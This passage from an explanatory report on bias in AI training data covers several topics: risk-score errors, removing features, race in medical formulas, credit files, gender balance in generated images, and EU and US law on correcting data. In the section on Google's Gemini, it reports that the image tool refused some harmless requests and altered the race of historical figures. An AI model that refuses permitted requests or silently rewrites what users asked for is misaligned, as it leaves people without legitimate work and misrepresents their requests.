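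The effect of a false positive depends on how the score is used. Suppose a court sentences people rated low-risk to one year and people rated high-risk to two. If the false-positive rate is 20 percentage points higher for Black defendants, then among defendants who would not have been re-arrested, Black defendants serve on average 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, longer than white defendants. Chouldechova points out that some risk scores have a different purpose. US federal courts use one called PCRA to decide who needs help to avoid reoffending, so a high score may bring a benefit, which the group with more false positives would receive more often.

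### Removing a feature that others duplicate

A developer may try to close these gaps by deleting the features that produce them. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that this can make a model less accurate even if the deleted feature adds no information to the other features.

Suppose an employee's performance depends on three skills, y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and the records contain a fourth feature, s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training example is someone with z₁ = 1 and no other skills, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many formulas fit this example, and the training procedure picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Without s, that formula is 2z₁, which ignores the other two skills. With s, it is z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. This gives z₂ the correct weight but gives z₃ a weight of −2 instead of 2. Deleting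 s therefore hurts people who differ mainly in the second skill and helps people who differ mainly in the third.

They tested the idea on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained a small neural network on 1,000 photographs to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, both with and without a separate feature recording whether the person wore earrings. The table shows its accuracy on new photographs, averaged over 50 runs.

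| People in the photographs | Share of the data | Accuracy with the earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

The loss averaged one point, but some groups gained much more than that and others lost much more. The gains went to people the model had misjudged by relying on earrings, and the worst-served group gained most, so a developer might well accept the average loss. The case for deletion was stronger in a second test, on toxic comments. Hiding words such as "gay" lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%, but it also made the model more even in how often it caught toxic comments containing different identity words. Across 17 such words, the largest gap fell from 70.1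 points to 28.4.

Some of the accuracy loss from deleting a feature is avoidable. Khani and Liang used the model with the earrings feature to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a second model on those labels without that feature. The second model was right 83.2% of the time. In a separate test on handwritten digits, deleting a feature reduced accuracy less as the training set grew. But deleting one misleading feature can also make a model depend more on another. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour, the model relied more on earrings.

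### Sex, ancestry and race in medicine

Deleting a variable does more harm when nothing else in the records contains the same information. About 1 in 40 people of Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry carries a harmful variant of the BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene, compared with roughly 1 in 400 people in the general population. These variants greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. If a clinic removed ancestry from the model it uses to choose whom to invite for testing, and had no family histories to use instead, it would miss carriers or need far more tests to find them. Sex belongs in a model of breast-cancer risk for the same reason, since men account for only about 1% of cases.

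Race has a worse record as a medical variable. American laboratories used to estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, with a formula that multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. In the studies behind the formula, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function. Some researchers attributed this to muscle mass, but the evidence was weak. A yes-or-no category for race is also a crude substitute for measuring whatever caused the difference.

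The adjustment could delay treatment. American patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their estimated function falls to 20. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would have received an adjusted estimate of 18 × 1.159, or about 21, and had to wait. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula that leaves out race.

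Dropping race from the formula did not remove the errors. When its developers tested the new formula against measured kidney function, its estimates were typically about four units too low for Black patients and about four too high for others. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the formula more accurate and narrowed the difference between the groups, so better measurement solved more of the problem than either including or removing race.

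A developer should therefore ask why an attribute predicts the outcome and whether a direct measurement could replace that attribute. The answers can differ between attributes in the same model. For example, the American Heart Association's 2023 calculator for heart disease dropped race but kept separate formulas for women and men.

### Correct records that contain less information

Records can be accurate for everyone and still be less useful for one group. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) studied this in US mortgage lending, using credit reports on 50 million people. A lender learns little from a "thin" file, which shows few loans or only a short credit history, even if everything in it is accurate.

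To judge how well credit scores predicted default, the researchers also needed outcomes for people whose mortgage applications had failed. They used those people's repayment records on other debts, such as car loans, after checking that defaults on such debts closely tracked mortgage defaults among approved applicants. Measured by AUC, the scores predicted default 7–9% less accurately for minority and low-income applicants.

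Differences in the files themselves, including sparse histories, past defaults and a lack of varied accounts, explained about half of the gap. The scoring method was not the main cause, since training a separate model for each group or giving disadvantaged groups more weight in training barely narrowed the gap.

Noisy scores hurt good borrowers because a sensible lender discounts them. If creditworthiness has a standard deviation of 1 within a group and the score's error has a standard deviation of σ, the best estimate for an applicant is

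group average + (score − group average) ÷ (1 + σ²)

Blattner and Nelson estimate that σ is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. Suppose it is 0.5 for the majority and 1.1 for the minority, and that both groups have the same average. A score one point above average then gives an estimate of 0.80 for a majority applicant and 0.45 for a minority applicant. A lender that requires 0.6 approves only the majority applicant. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes the general pattern, in which groups that are harder to predict get less extreme scores, so a system that picks the most extreme cases tends to select fewer people from those groups. The effect reverses if the cutoff is below average, because fewer people in the noisier group get very low estimates.

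Blattner and Nelson calculate that making scores equally precise would remove about half of the gap in approval rates. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders had rejected by mistake. They simulated an ideal case that held real differences in default risk constant, and did not test a particular source of new data, such as rent payments. Still, deleting the credit score would leave lenders knowing even less about these applicants, and reweighting the existing files barely helped. The problem also perpetuates itself, because people who are denied loans can't build the credit history they need to get one later.

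This is the most hopeful case of an unequal world, since better data can make both predictions more accurate and approval rates more equal. The hiring firm might benefit in the same way, but less. If résumés are less informative about applicants from B, the firm could use a work trial to identify qualified people whom the model would have missed. It could find at most 100, because only 100 applicants from B are qualified.

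### Who should appear in a picture of a nurse?

Image generators raise a different problem, since drawing a woman does not deny any applicant a job. There are at least four defensible views on what share of the pictures should show women.

| Target | Women in 100 pictures of nurses | Argument for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in web images | Whatever the training images contain | The developer imposes no view | The web is not a census |
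| Share in the workforce | 87, for US registered nurses | Matches the facts | Which country, year and job? |
| Equal shares | 50 | Doesn't suggest that nursing is for women | Misstates who does the job |
| What the request implies | Depends on the request | Suits the user's purpose | The system has to work out the context |

The 87% is a Bureau of Labor Statistics figure for 2025, cited in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026). The figure is less clear for other jobs. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) had to decide what counts as a "cleaner", since women make up about 29% of US janitors but 89% of maids and housekeepers. Similarly, "scientist" covers both physicists, who are about 20% women, and psychologists, who are about 75% women.

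Even a developer who wants a model's pictures to match the workforce's sex ratio may not get that result. A single picture usually shows one person, so a model that always draws the likelier sex turns an 87% share into 100%, just as a cutoff turned a 25-point gap into a 100-point gap in the first hiring example. For *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues made 500 pictures of nurses with each of six open-weight models, and all 3,000 showed a woman. Surgeons were at least 92% male in five of the models. In the sixth, FLUX.1-dev, they were mostly women, but asking for a "corporate" portrait instead of a "beautiful" one raised the share of men from 5% to 67%.

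Most other recent measurements also find that the gender balance in model outputs differs from that of the actual workforce, usually by overrepresenting men. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested commercial models on 75 occupations.

| Occupations | Men among US workers | Men in generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
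| Not stereotyped | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

According to the paper's text, the models showed fewer men in the stereotypically female jobs than the labour data do, but its figures show slightly more, a difference that could be due to chance. By those figures, the models exaggerated men's share of male jobs but not women's share of female ones. The results varied greatly by model. Amazon's Nova Canvas drew men in 64% of pictures for male jobs and 37.5% for female jobs, a smaller difference than in the workforce. The author's company sells the testing tool, but a person who checked 140 of the images agreed with the tool's judgements 96% of the time.

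Gupta and Brown found a stronger bias towards men in four versions of Stable Diffusion. On average, women's share of the pictures was 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the jobs. Women are 82% of US social workers but appeared in 22% of one version's pictures of social workers. The bias grew from the first version to the third, SDXL, and then shrank in the fourth. In a small comparison on five occupations, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 showed men 68.5% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models.

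The evidence isn't unanimous. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, compared five models with German employment statistics and found no exaggeration overall. But they could only compare broad sectors, roughly matched to 151 occupations, so a model that overstated men among surgeons and women among nurses might have looked accurate for healthcare as a whole. DALL·E 3 produced equal numbers of men and women in their tests. *The Digital Mirror* (2025), which used Finnish statistics, found that the same model showed women in only 46.8% of pictures for jobs that are more than 90% female, and in 3.2% for evenly split jobs. Another generator, Ideogram, stayed close to the real workforce. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that one audit of a model will hold for other prompts or settings.

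When a model's images exaggerate gender imbalances in the workforce, the training images may already contain that exaggeration. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) compared Stable Diffusion with its own training data and at first found that the model amplified bias by 12.57%. But many training captions state a person's gender, unlike the test prompts. Much of the apparent amplification disappeared once the comparison used captions and prompts that were similar.

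Some image requests name no occupation, so there is no workforce for the results to match. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) asked two commercial models for images of "a person", "someone" and similar subjects. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced women 93.7% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 did so 29.4% of the time. An automatic classifier labelled more than 96% of all the people shown as white. With GPT Image 1.5, "a human being" was almost always a man, while "someone" was usually a woman. Neither pattern matches any plausible target. These models were current in January 2026, so later ones may behave differently.

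### Gemini's misplaced diversity

A company can correct an image generator's output without changing the training data, but the best-known attempt went wrong. In February 2024, Google added pictures of people to its Gemini app. Within weeks, users were sharing historical scenes in which people, including America's founding fathers, were shown as implausible races. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" and that Google paused the feature.

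Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He explained that the Gemini app used an image model called Imagen 2, and that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people. Someone who asks for a picture of football players, for example, probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

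Raghavan did not describe the mechanism. A news report in the AI Incident Database suggests that Gemini inserted terms such as "South Asian" into users' requests before passing them to the image model, as OpenAI had done with its own generator since July 2022.

This kind of correction is easy to make and reverse. Google could switch the feature off without retraining anything. But the effects are hard to control. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) added diversity wording to requests and found that models responded unevenly. DALL·E 3 showed only women as chief executives and software engineers, and Grok-2 showed few or no white people in several occupations. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) measured the problem that embarrassed Google and found that two methods of adding diversity lowered accuracy about who took part in historical events by 11.03%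 on average. Another version was meant to avoid this by first looking up the historical facts and adding them to the request.

Balancing the training images wouldn't necessarily have been safer, because a model trained on equal numbers of every group in every role might also get the founding fathers wrong. The underlying fault was applying one target to two kinds of request. A request for "the founding fathers" has a factual answer, while "a football player" leaves the choice open. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction for language models, between questions of fact, such as who is subject to the US military draft (men and not women), and questions of value. The paper tested ten models on 16,000 questions and found that methods for reducing bias can backfire when a difference between groups matters.

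Such mistakes may be easier to fix than they look. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models can often recognise relevant differences but default to treating everyone the same when they must identify the difference and decide what to do about it in a single step. Splitting the task into two steps produced significantly better results across ten models. An image generator could likewise check whether a request has a factual answer before choosing a target.

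*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) proposes letting users choose the mix of skin tones in pictures generated from open requests such as "a doctor". A language model turns the request into several, each specifying a skin tone, in proportions that are equal, match those of a region or follow the user's own figures. This suits a textbook publisher who knows what a set of 50 pictures should look like. Most people want one picture and won't choose a mix, so the developer still has to set the default.

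### Three positions on the hiring firm

People who agree on every fact about the two groups can still disagree about what the firm should do. One view is that it should hire the 400 qualified applicants. All of them get jobs, whatever their group, and nobody loses one because of other people's history. If the jobs are in surgery or aviation, the public also has a strong interest in the firm hiring qualified people. The 25-point gap in hiring remains, but on this view it is evidence of a problem in schools or housing that the firm didn't cause and can't solve by hiring people who can't do the work.

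This position is strongest when the firm can tell who is qualified. With imperfect information, a model fitted to accurate data pulls each applicant's score towards the average for similar people, so a qualified member of B can miss out because others in B are unqualified. In the model with 80% precision, 20 of B's 100 qualified people miss out, as do 20% of A's. If B's records contained less information, as thin credit files do, a larger share of its qualified people would miss out.

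Others argue that an employer shouldn't perpetuate past injustice. If B has fewer qualified people because its schools were worse, hiring strictly on qualifications disadvantages its members again. It may also contribute to a gap in the next generation, since jobs bring experience, income and contacts. Friedler and colleagues describe this moral argument for balancing.

On this view the firm hires 240 people from A and 160 from B. This harms the 60 qualified people from A who are not hired, some of whom may have had hard lives themselves, and whoever depends on the work of the 60 unqualified people from B. Those 60 may also suffer if they fail at a job they weren't ready for. The argument is therefore more persuasive for jobs that people can learn quickly than for jobs such as flying planes, where hiring unqualified people would be unacceptable. If the firm can train most of the 60 within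 a few months, the harm is mainly a temporary loss of output and the disappointment of the 60 from A.

A third approach keeps the predictions accurate and changes what the firm does with them. Suppose the firm hires the 400 qualified applicants and offers 200 training places to people it rejected, and half the trainees become qualified. If it reserves every place for B, 100 more members of B qualify, and half of each group is then qualified. If it draws names by lottery from all 600 rejected applicants, about 100 places go to each group, because each has 300 unqualified members, and the gap narrows only from 25 points to about 21. A firm that wants to close the gap therefore has to direct more of the help to B, if the law allows.

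The same approach works for other predictions. A court that expects a defendant to miss a hearing can send reminders or arrange transport instead of keeping him in jail, so a false alarm does little harm. A hospital that predicts illness accurately can give more help to the patients who need it. But somebody has to pay for the help. A firm that keeps its accurate predictions and never funds the training gets the same result as under the first position. The help also comes too late for the people the firm rejects this year.

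For hiring, the third approach seems the best starting point, because it keeps the choice visible. If the firm instead balances its records, 40% of each group will appear qualified, when the true figures are 50% for A and 25% for B. A model trained on those records will tend to score people from B too high and people from A too low. A manager can't tell how much of a score reflects ability and how much reflects a decision about fairness, and won't know which new employees need training. With accurate scores, the firm can still decide to give 20 or 60 jobs to people from B who would otherwise miss out, but it has to state the number and defend it.

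## What the law requires and permits

Where the hiring firm operates affects whether it is required, or even allowed, to change its data. European Union law requires the developers of some systems to examine their training data for bias, and since July 2026 it has let more companies use sensitive personal data to do so. The United States imposes no such general duty, and its discrimination law may forbid some corrections because they depend on people's race or sex.

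### Article 10 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include most software for selecting job applicants, scoring borrowers or admitting students. Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test these systems. The current text, published online as the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The standard depends on the system's purpose, and the data must suit the place and setting where people will use the system. A developer can meet the standard by combining datasets that would be inadequate alone.

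The qualifying words matter because no large dataset is free of errors. The Commission's summary above the legal text omits those words, but it isn't binding.

Developers must also look for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take "appropriate measures" against any they find. Under Article 10, this duty applies especially to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as when crime predictions determine where police make the next arrests. The article also requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data measure. The makers of the American health algorithm would have had to write down that they were using cost to represent medical need. A reviewer could then have questioned that assumption, although writing it down wouldn't have corrected the label.

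Article 10 doesn't settle what to do when accurate data reflect real inequality. Accurate records must still be examined for bias, but the article sets no maximum gap between groups and doesn't require equal hiring rates. It relies on existing discrimination law, under which a neutral practice that disadvantages a group can be lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way of pursuing a legitimate aim. If group B really has fewer qualified applicants, the firm could probably keep its records, provided it can show that it looked for bias and that the job requires the qualification.

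### Finding bias with data that privacy law restricts

To measure a gap between ethnic groups, or to reweight the data, a developer must know or guess who belongs to which group. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Guessing ethnicity from names doesn't avoid the prohibition, since the EU's Court of Justice has treated information that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait as sensitive too. Sex and age are not special categories, so the developer can usually compare men with women under the ordinary privacy rules.

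The original AI Act limited its exception for finding and correcting bias to providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) widened the exception and moved it to a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. Under the definitions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses one. A firm that builds its own hiring model is therefore a provider, and a firm that licenses one is a deployer.

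Article 4a covers both, for all AI systems and models. Providers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data for the checks that Article 10 requires. Everyone else may use them only to deal with the same serious kinds of bias, and Article 4a doesn't oblige them to look. In every case the use must be "strictly necessary" and meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
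- The company limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the company documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
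- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

Strict necessity probably limits how much data a company may use, as well as whether it may use any. If data on 2,000 applicants is enough to measure a gap, the company would struggle to justify recording the ethnicity of 100,000.

The duty to delete makes repeated testing harder. A firm that corrects a bias in March and deletes the data can't rerun the same test after an update in September. It can keep totals for each group, if the groups are large enough that nobody is identifiable, but a new test needs new data and a new justification. The ban on access by others also complicates outside audits, though the firm could run the auditor's program itself and hand over only the totals.

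In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supported the wider exception in the Commission's draft in principle but wanted tighter limits. They accepted that undetected bias may put more people at risk than using sensitive data to find it. But they asked for the return of the word "strictly", which the draft had dropped from the necessity requirement. They also wanted the exception for lower-risk systems to cover only sufficiently serious harm, with examples. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council and the European Parliament restored strict necessity. The final regulation met most of the other objections too, because it lists the kinds of bias that count and gives the example of a tool that scores applications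 for public permits.

It did not satisfy EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, whose *The AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that the exception could make sensitive data a normal part of AI development, and that recent AI tools can easily re-identify people in pseudonymised records. It adds that regulators will find misuse harder to detect in systems that aren't high-risk, because most of the Act's duties don't apply to them. This last objection seems the strongest, since in practice the company itself first judges whether the data are necessary. But without an exception, the law could stop a company from checking for ethnic bias, and the company could then truthfully report that it had no evidence of any.

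### Postponed duties

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the regulation that widened the exception also postponed them. The European Union explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Companies can rely on Article 4a |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 10, for listed uses such as hiring, education and credit |
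| 2 August 2028 | Article 10, for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The EDPB and EDPS conceded that some of the reasons for delay might be partly objective, but worried about its effect on fundamental rights. EDRi points out that the delay gives companies a reason to launch early. Systems already on the market at the relevant date, other than those for public authorities, are exempt until their design changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 with poor training data could therefore stay on sale. It is unclear whether retraining it on corrected data would count as a significant change. If it does, companies would have a reason to leave faulty data uncorrected to keep the exemption. Existing privacy and discrimination laws still apply in the meantime.

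### Code, data and design in American law

In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026), the legal scholar Edwin Eboigbe argues that "AI bias" has no single legal answer because it has at least three sources. He classifies a discriminatory rule that someone wrote into the code as disparate treatment. He classifies a pattern that a system learned from skewed training data as disparate impact, because nobody wrote a discriminatory rule. He places untested design choices, such as which outcome to predict, under a less developed theory, which holds that companies have a duty to investigate.

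Eboigbe warns that a good defence against one category of claim can be useless or harmful against another. If the hiring firm pleads that it never looked at anyone's race, this helps against a claim that it wrote a racist rule. But it doesn't answer a claim about the model's effects, and it might support a claim that the firm failed to investigate.

Real cases can fall into more than one category. Predicting medical costs was a design choice, but it did harm because of a pattern in the data. A remedy can also create a new legal problem. If the firm finds that its data disadvantage group B and programs the training procedure to give some of B's records extra weight, its code now uses group membership.

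### When a correction is itself discrimination

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on discrimination at work, sets out three steps for a disparate-impact case. The applicants must first show that a practice causes a disparity. The firm's records would make this easy, because B's hiring rate is half of A's and US agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. The firm can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win if they identify an alternative that serves the business with less disparity and the firm refuses to adopt it. A better label or a cleaner dataset could be such an alternative.

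Correcting the disparity can itself lead to a discrimination claim. New Haven, Connecticut, held promotion exams for firefighters in 2003. On the exam for lieutenants, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed then sued for disparate treatment, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled in their favour by five votes to four.

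The Court held that an employer can't discard exam results because of the race of the people who did well, unless it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. In addition to unequal pass rates, the city needed strong evidence that the exams weren't job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparity.

The hiring firm would face a similar risk if it scored this year's applicants, disliked the selection rates by race and rescored everyone with a reweighted model. People from group A who lost their places could sue. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that members of a majority group don't have to meet a higher standard of proof than other plaintiffs.

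The main reply is that choosing better data before making any decision is different, because nobody has yet earned a score to lose. The *Ricci* opinion allows employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argued in 2017 that the ruling therefore doesn't stop an employer from auditing a hiring algorithm and changing it for future use.

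This argument is persuasive when the firm replaces a bad label or reassesses applications by the same rules for both groups. It is weaker for weights that depend on race, because the firm has classified people by race to build the model, even if the finished model treats identical applications the same way. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on such methods. The table roughly ranks the risks, assuming that A and B are racial groups.

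| Change | Where the firm uses race | Risk under Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the label for everyone | Nowhere | Low |
| Blindly reassess all rejected applications | Nowhere | Low |
| Collect more training records from B | In gathering data | Fairly low |
| Reweight or delete old records by race | In training | Unsettled |
| Rescore applicants after seeing results by race | In changing results | High without strong evidence |
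| Add points or lower the cutoff for B | In the decision | Prohibited for employment tests |

The last prohibition dates from 1991 and also covers adjustments by sex, religion or national origin. One ethical view of accurate data would allow an employer to openly reserve jobs for people from B. An employer that did so would also run a serious legal risk, because the exceptions for voluntary affirmative action are narrow.

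### Three executive orders

President Trump issued three relevant orders in 2025. The first, in April, told federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows and to give such cases low priority. This reduces an employer's risk of a federal investigation over an uncorrected disparity. But the order can't repeal the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII, because Congress wrote them into the statute, so rejected applicants can still sue.

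The second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, came in July. It tells agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. One of its examples of what to avoid is an image generator that changed the race of the founding fathers, as Google's Gemini did. The order covers only federal purchasing, so it doesn't regulate a private firm's hiring model. But it gives developers that want federal customers a reason to document why they filtered or balanced their training text and how this affected factual accuracy.

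The third order, in December, targeted state AI laws. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and named a 2024 Colorado law as an example. The order claims that the law's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" may force models to produce false results to avoid affecting protected groups differently.

This claim has some merit if a company balances accurate data, but not if it corrects wrong labels. The Colorado law also required companies to take reasonable care to prevent *unlawful* differences, not to equalize rates, and they could have done so by collecting more informative data. The order therefore presented one possible response to the law as something the law might compel.

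### Colorado and federal pre-emption in late 2026

Colorado replaced its 2024 law before it took effect, so the claim about false results was directed at duties that never applied. Governor Jared Polis signed the new act, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026). Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* describes a shift from risk management and impact assessments to disclosure, record-keeping and consumer rights.

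The new act covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance and similar matters. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that someone who gets an unfavourable decision can ask how to correct factual errors in the personal data behind it, but can't correct opinions, predictions or scores. For example, an applicant could add a missing degree but couldn't change a manager's low rating. This right also doesn't appear to cover the old records used to train the model, so it will do little about biased labels.

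California's new rules take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's. Covered businesses must generally let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for hiring tools that assess only ability to do the job and do so without unlawful discrimination. Employers that rely on this exception have a reason to test their tools, since they will want evidence that the tools qualify.

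Colorado's draft rules from October keep the January date, although the attorney general's office has promised to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that this promise is not binding. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on its behalf for at least twelve months after the final rules. The AI company xAI challenged the older law in court in April, and Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended. But Zweifel-Keegan, writing in late November, still treated 1 January as the deadline, so companies should prepare for it.

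Federal law had not displaced these state rules by early December 2026. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill by a House Republican and a House Democrat that would pre-empt state laws for three years.

An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and a federal agency can override one only under powers that Congress has given it. The privacy group EPIC goes further, contending that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections, but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means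 for AI Policy*, 2026).

### What to record about a dataset

Article 10's list of data practices is a good template for a written record, even outside the EU. A datasheet from the dataset's creators can supply some of the information, but only the developer can explain its own decision. The table adds a few items that are useful under Article 4a and American law. The entries for the hiring firm are invented.

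| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The system's purpose and the people it will judge | Rank applicants for technician jobs in two cities |
| Where the data came from and why someone collected them | 1,000 past applications, collected for hiring |
| Who made the labels, and any cleaning | Eight managers; 30 withdrawn applications removed |
| What the label is assumed to measure | "Hired" stands for "able to do the job" |
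| Gaps in coverage | Few applicants over 55; none from the second city |
| Bias checks and their results | Blind reviewers passed 20 of 60 rejected applications from B and 6 of 60 from A |
| Options considered | Keep, relabel, reweight or refuse |
| The decision, its reason, its date and who made it | Relabel all 600 rejected applications before training |
| Results before and after, with margins of error | Selection and true-positive rates for each group |
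| Any use of sensitive data | Why other data would not do, who had access and when the firm deleted the data |

A firm's reason for keeping, changing or refusing a dataset should match its evidence. A firm that keeps a dataset should record why it believes the labels are accurate and why the job requires what they measure. If it changes the data, it should identify the fault, explain why a remedy that ignores group membership would not have been enough, and show that it chose the change before scoring any applicants. Under *Ricci*, a hiring gap of 25 points would be weak support for a race-conscious correction. The blind review would be stronger support because it is evidence that the old decisions were wrong. A firm that refuses a dataset should record which version it examined and which fault it couldn't repair.

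Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin, providers will need technical documentation that shows compliance, and equality bodies will be able to obtain it through the authorities that supervise the Act. In an American lawsuit, the other side can often demand internal test results, so a firm should take legal advice before it starts testing. It should also decide in advance who must respond to a bad result and by when, because a documented bad result that nobody acted on could be strong evidence against the firm.
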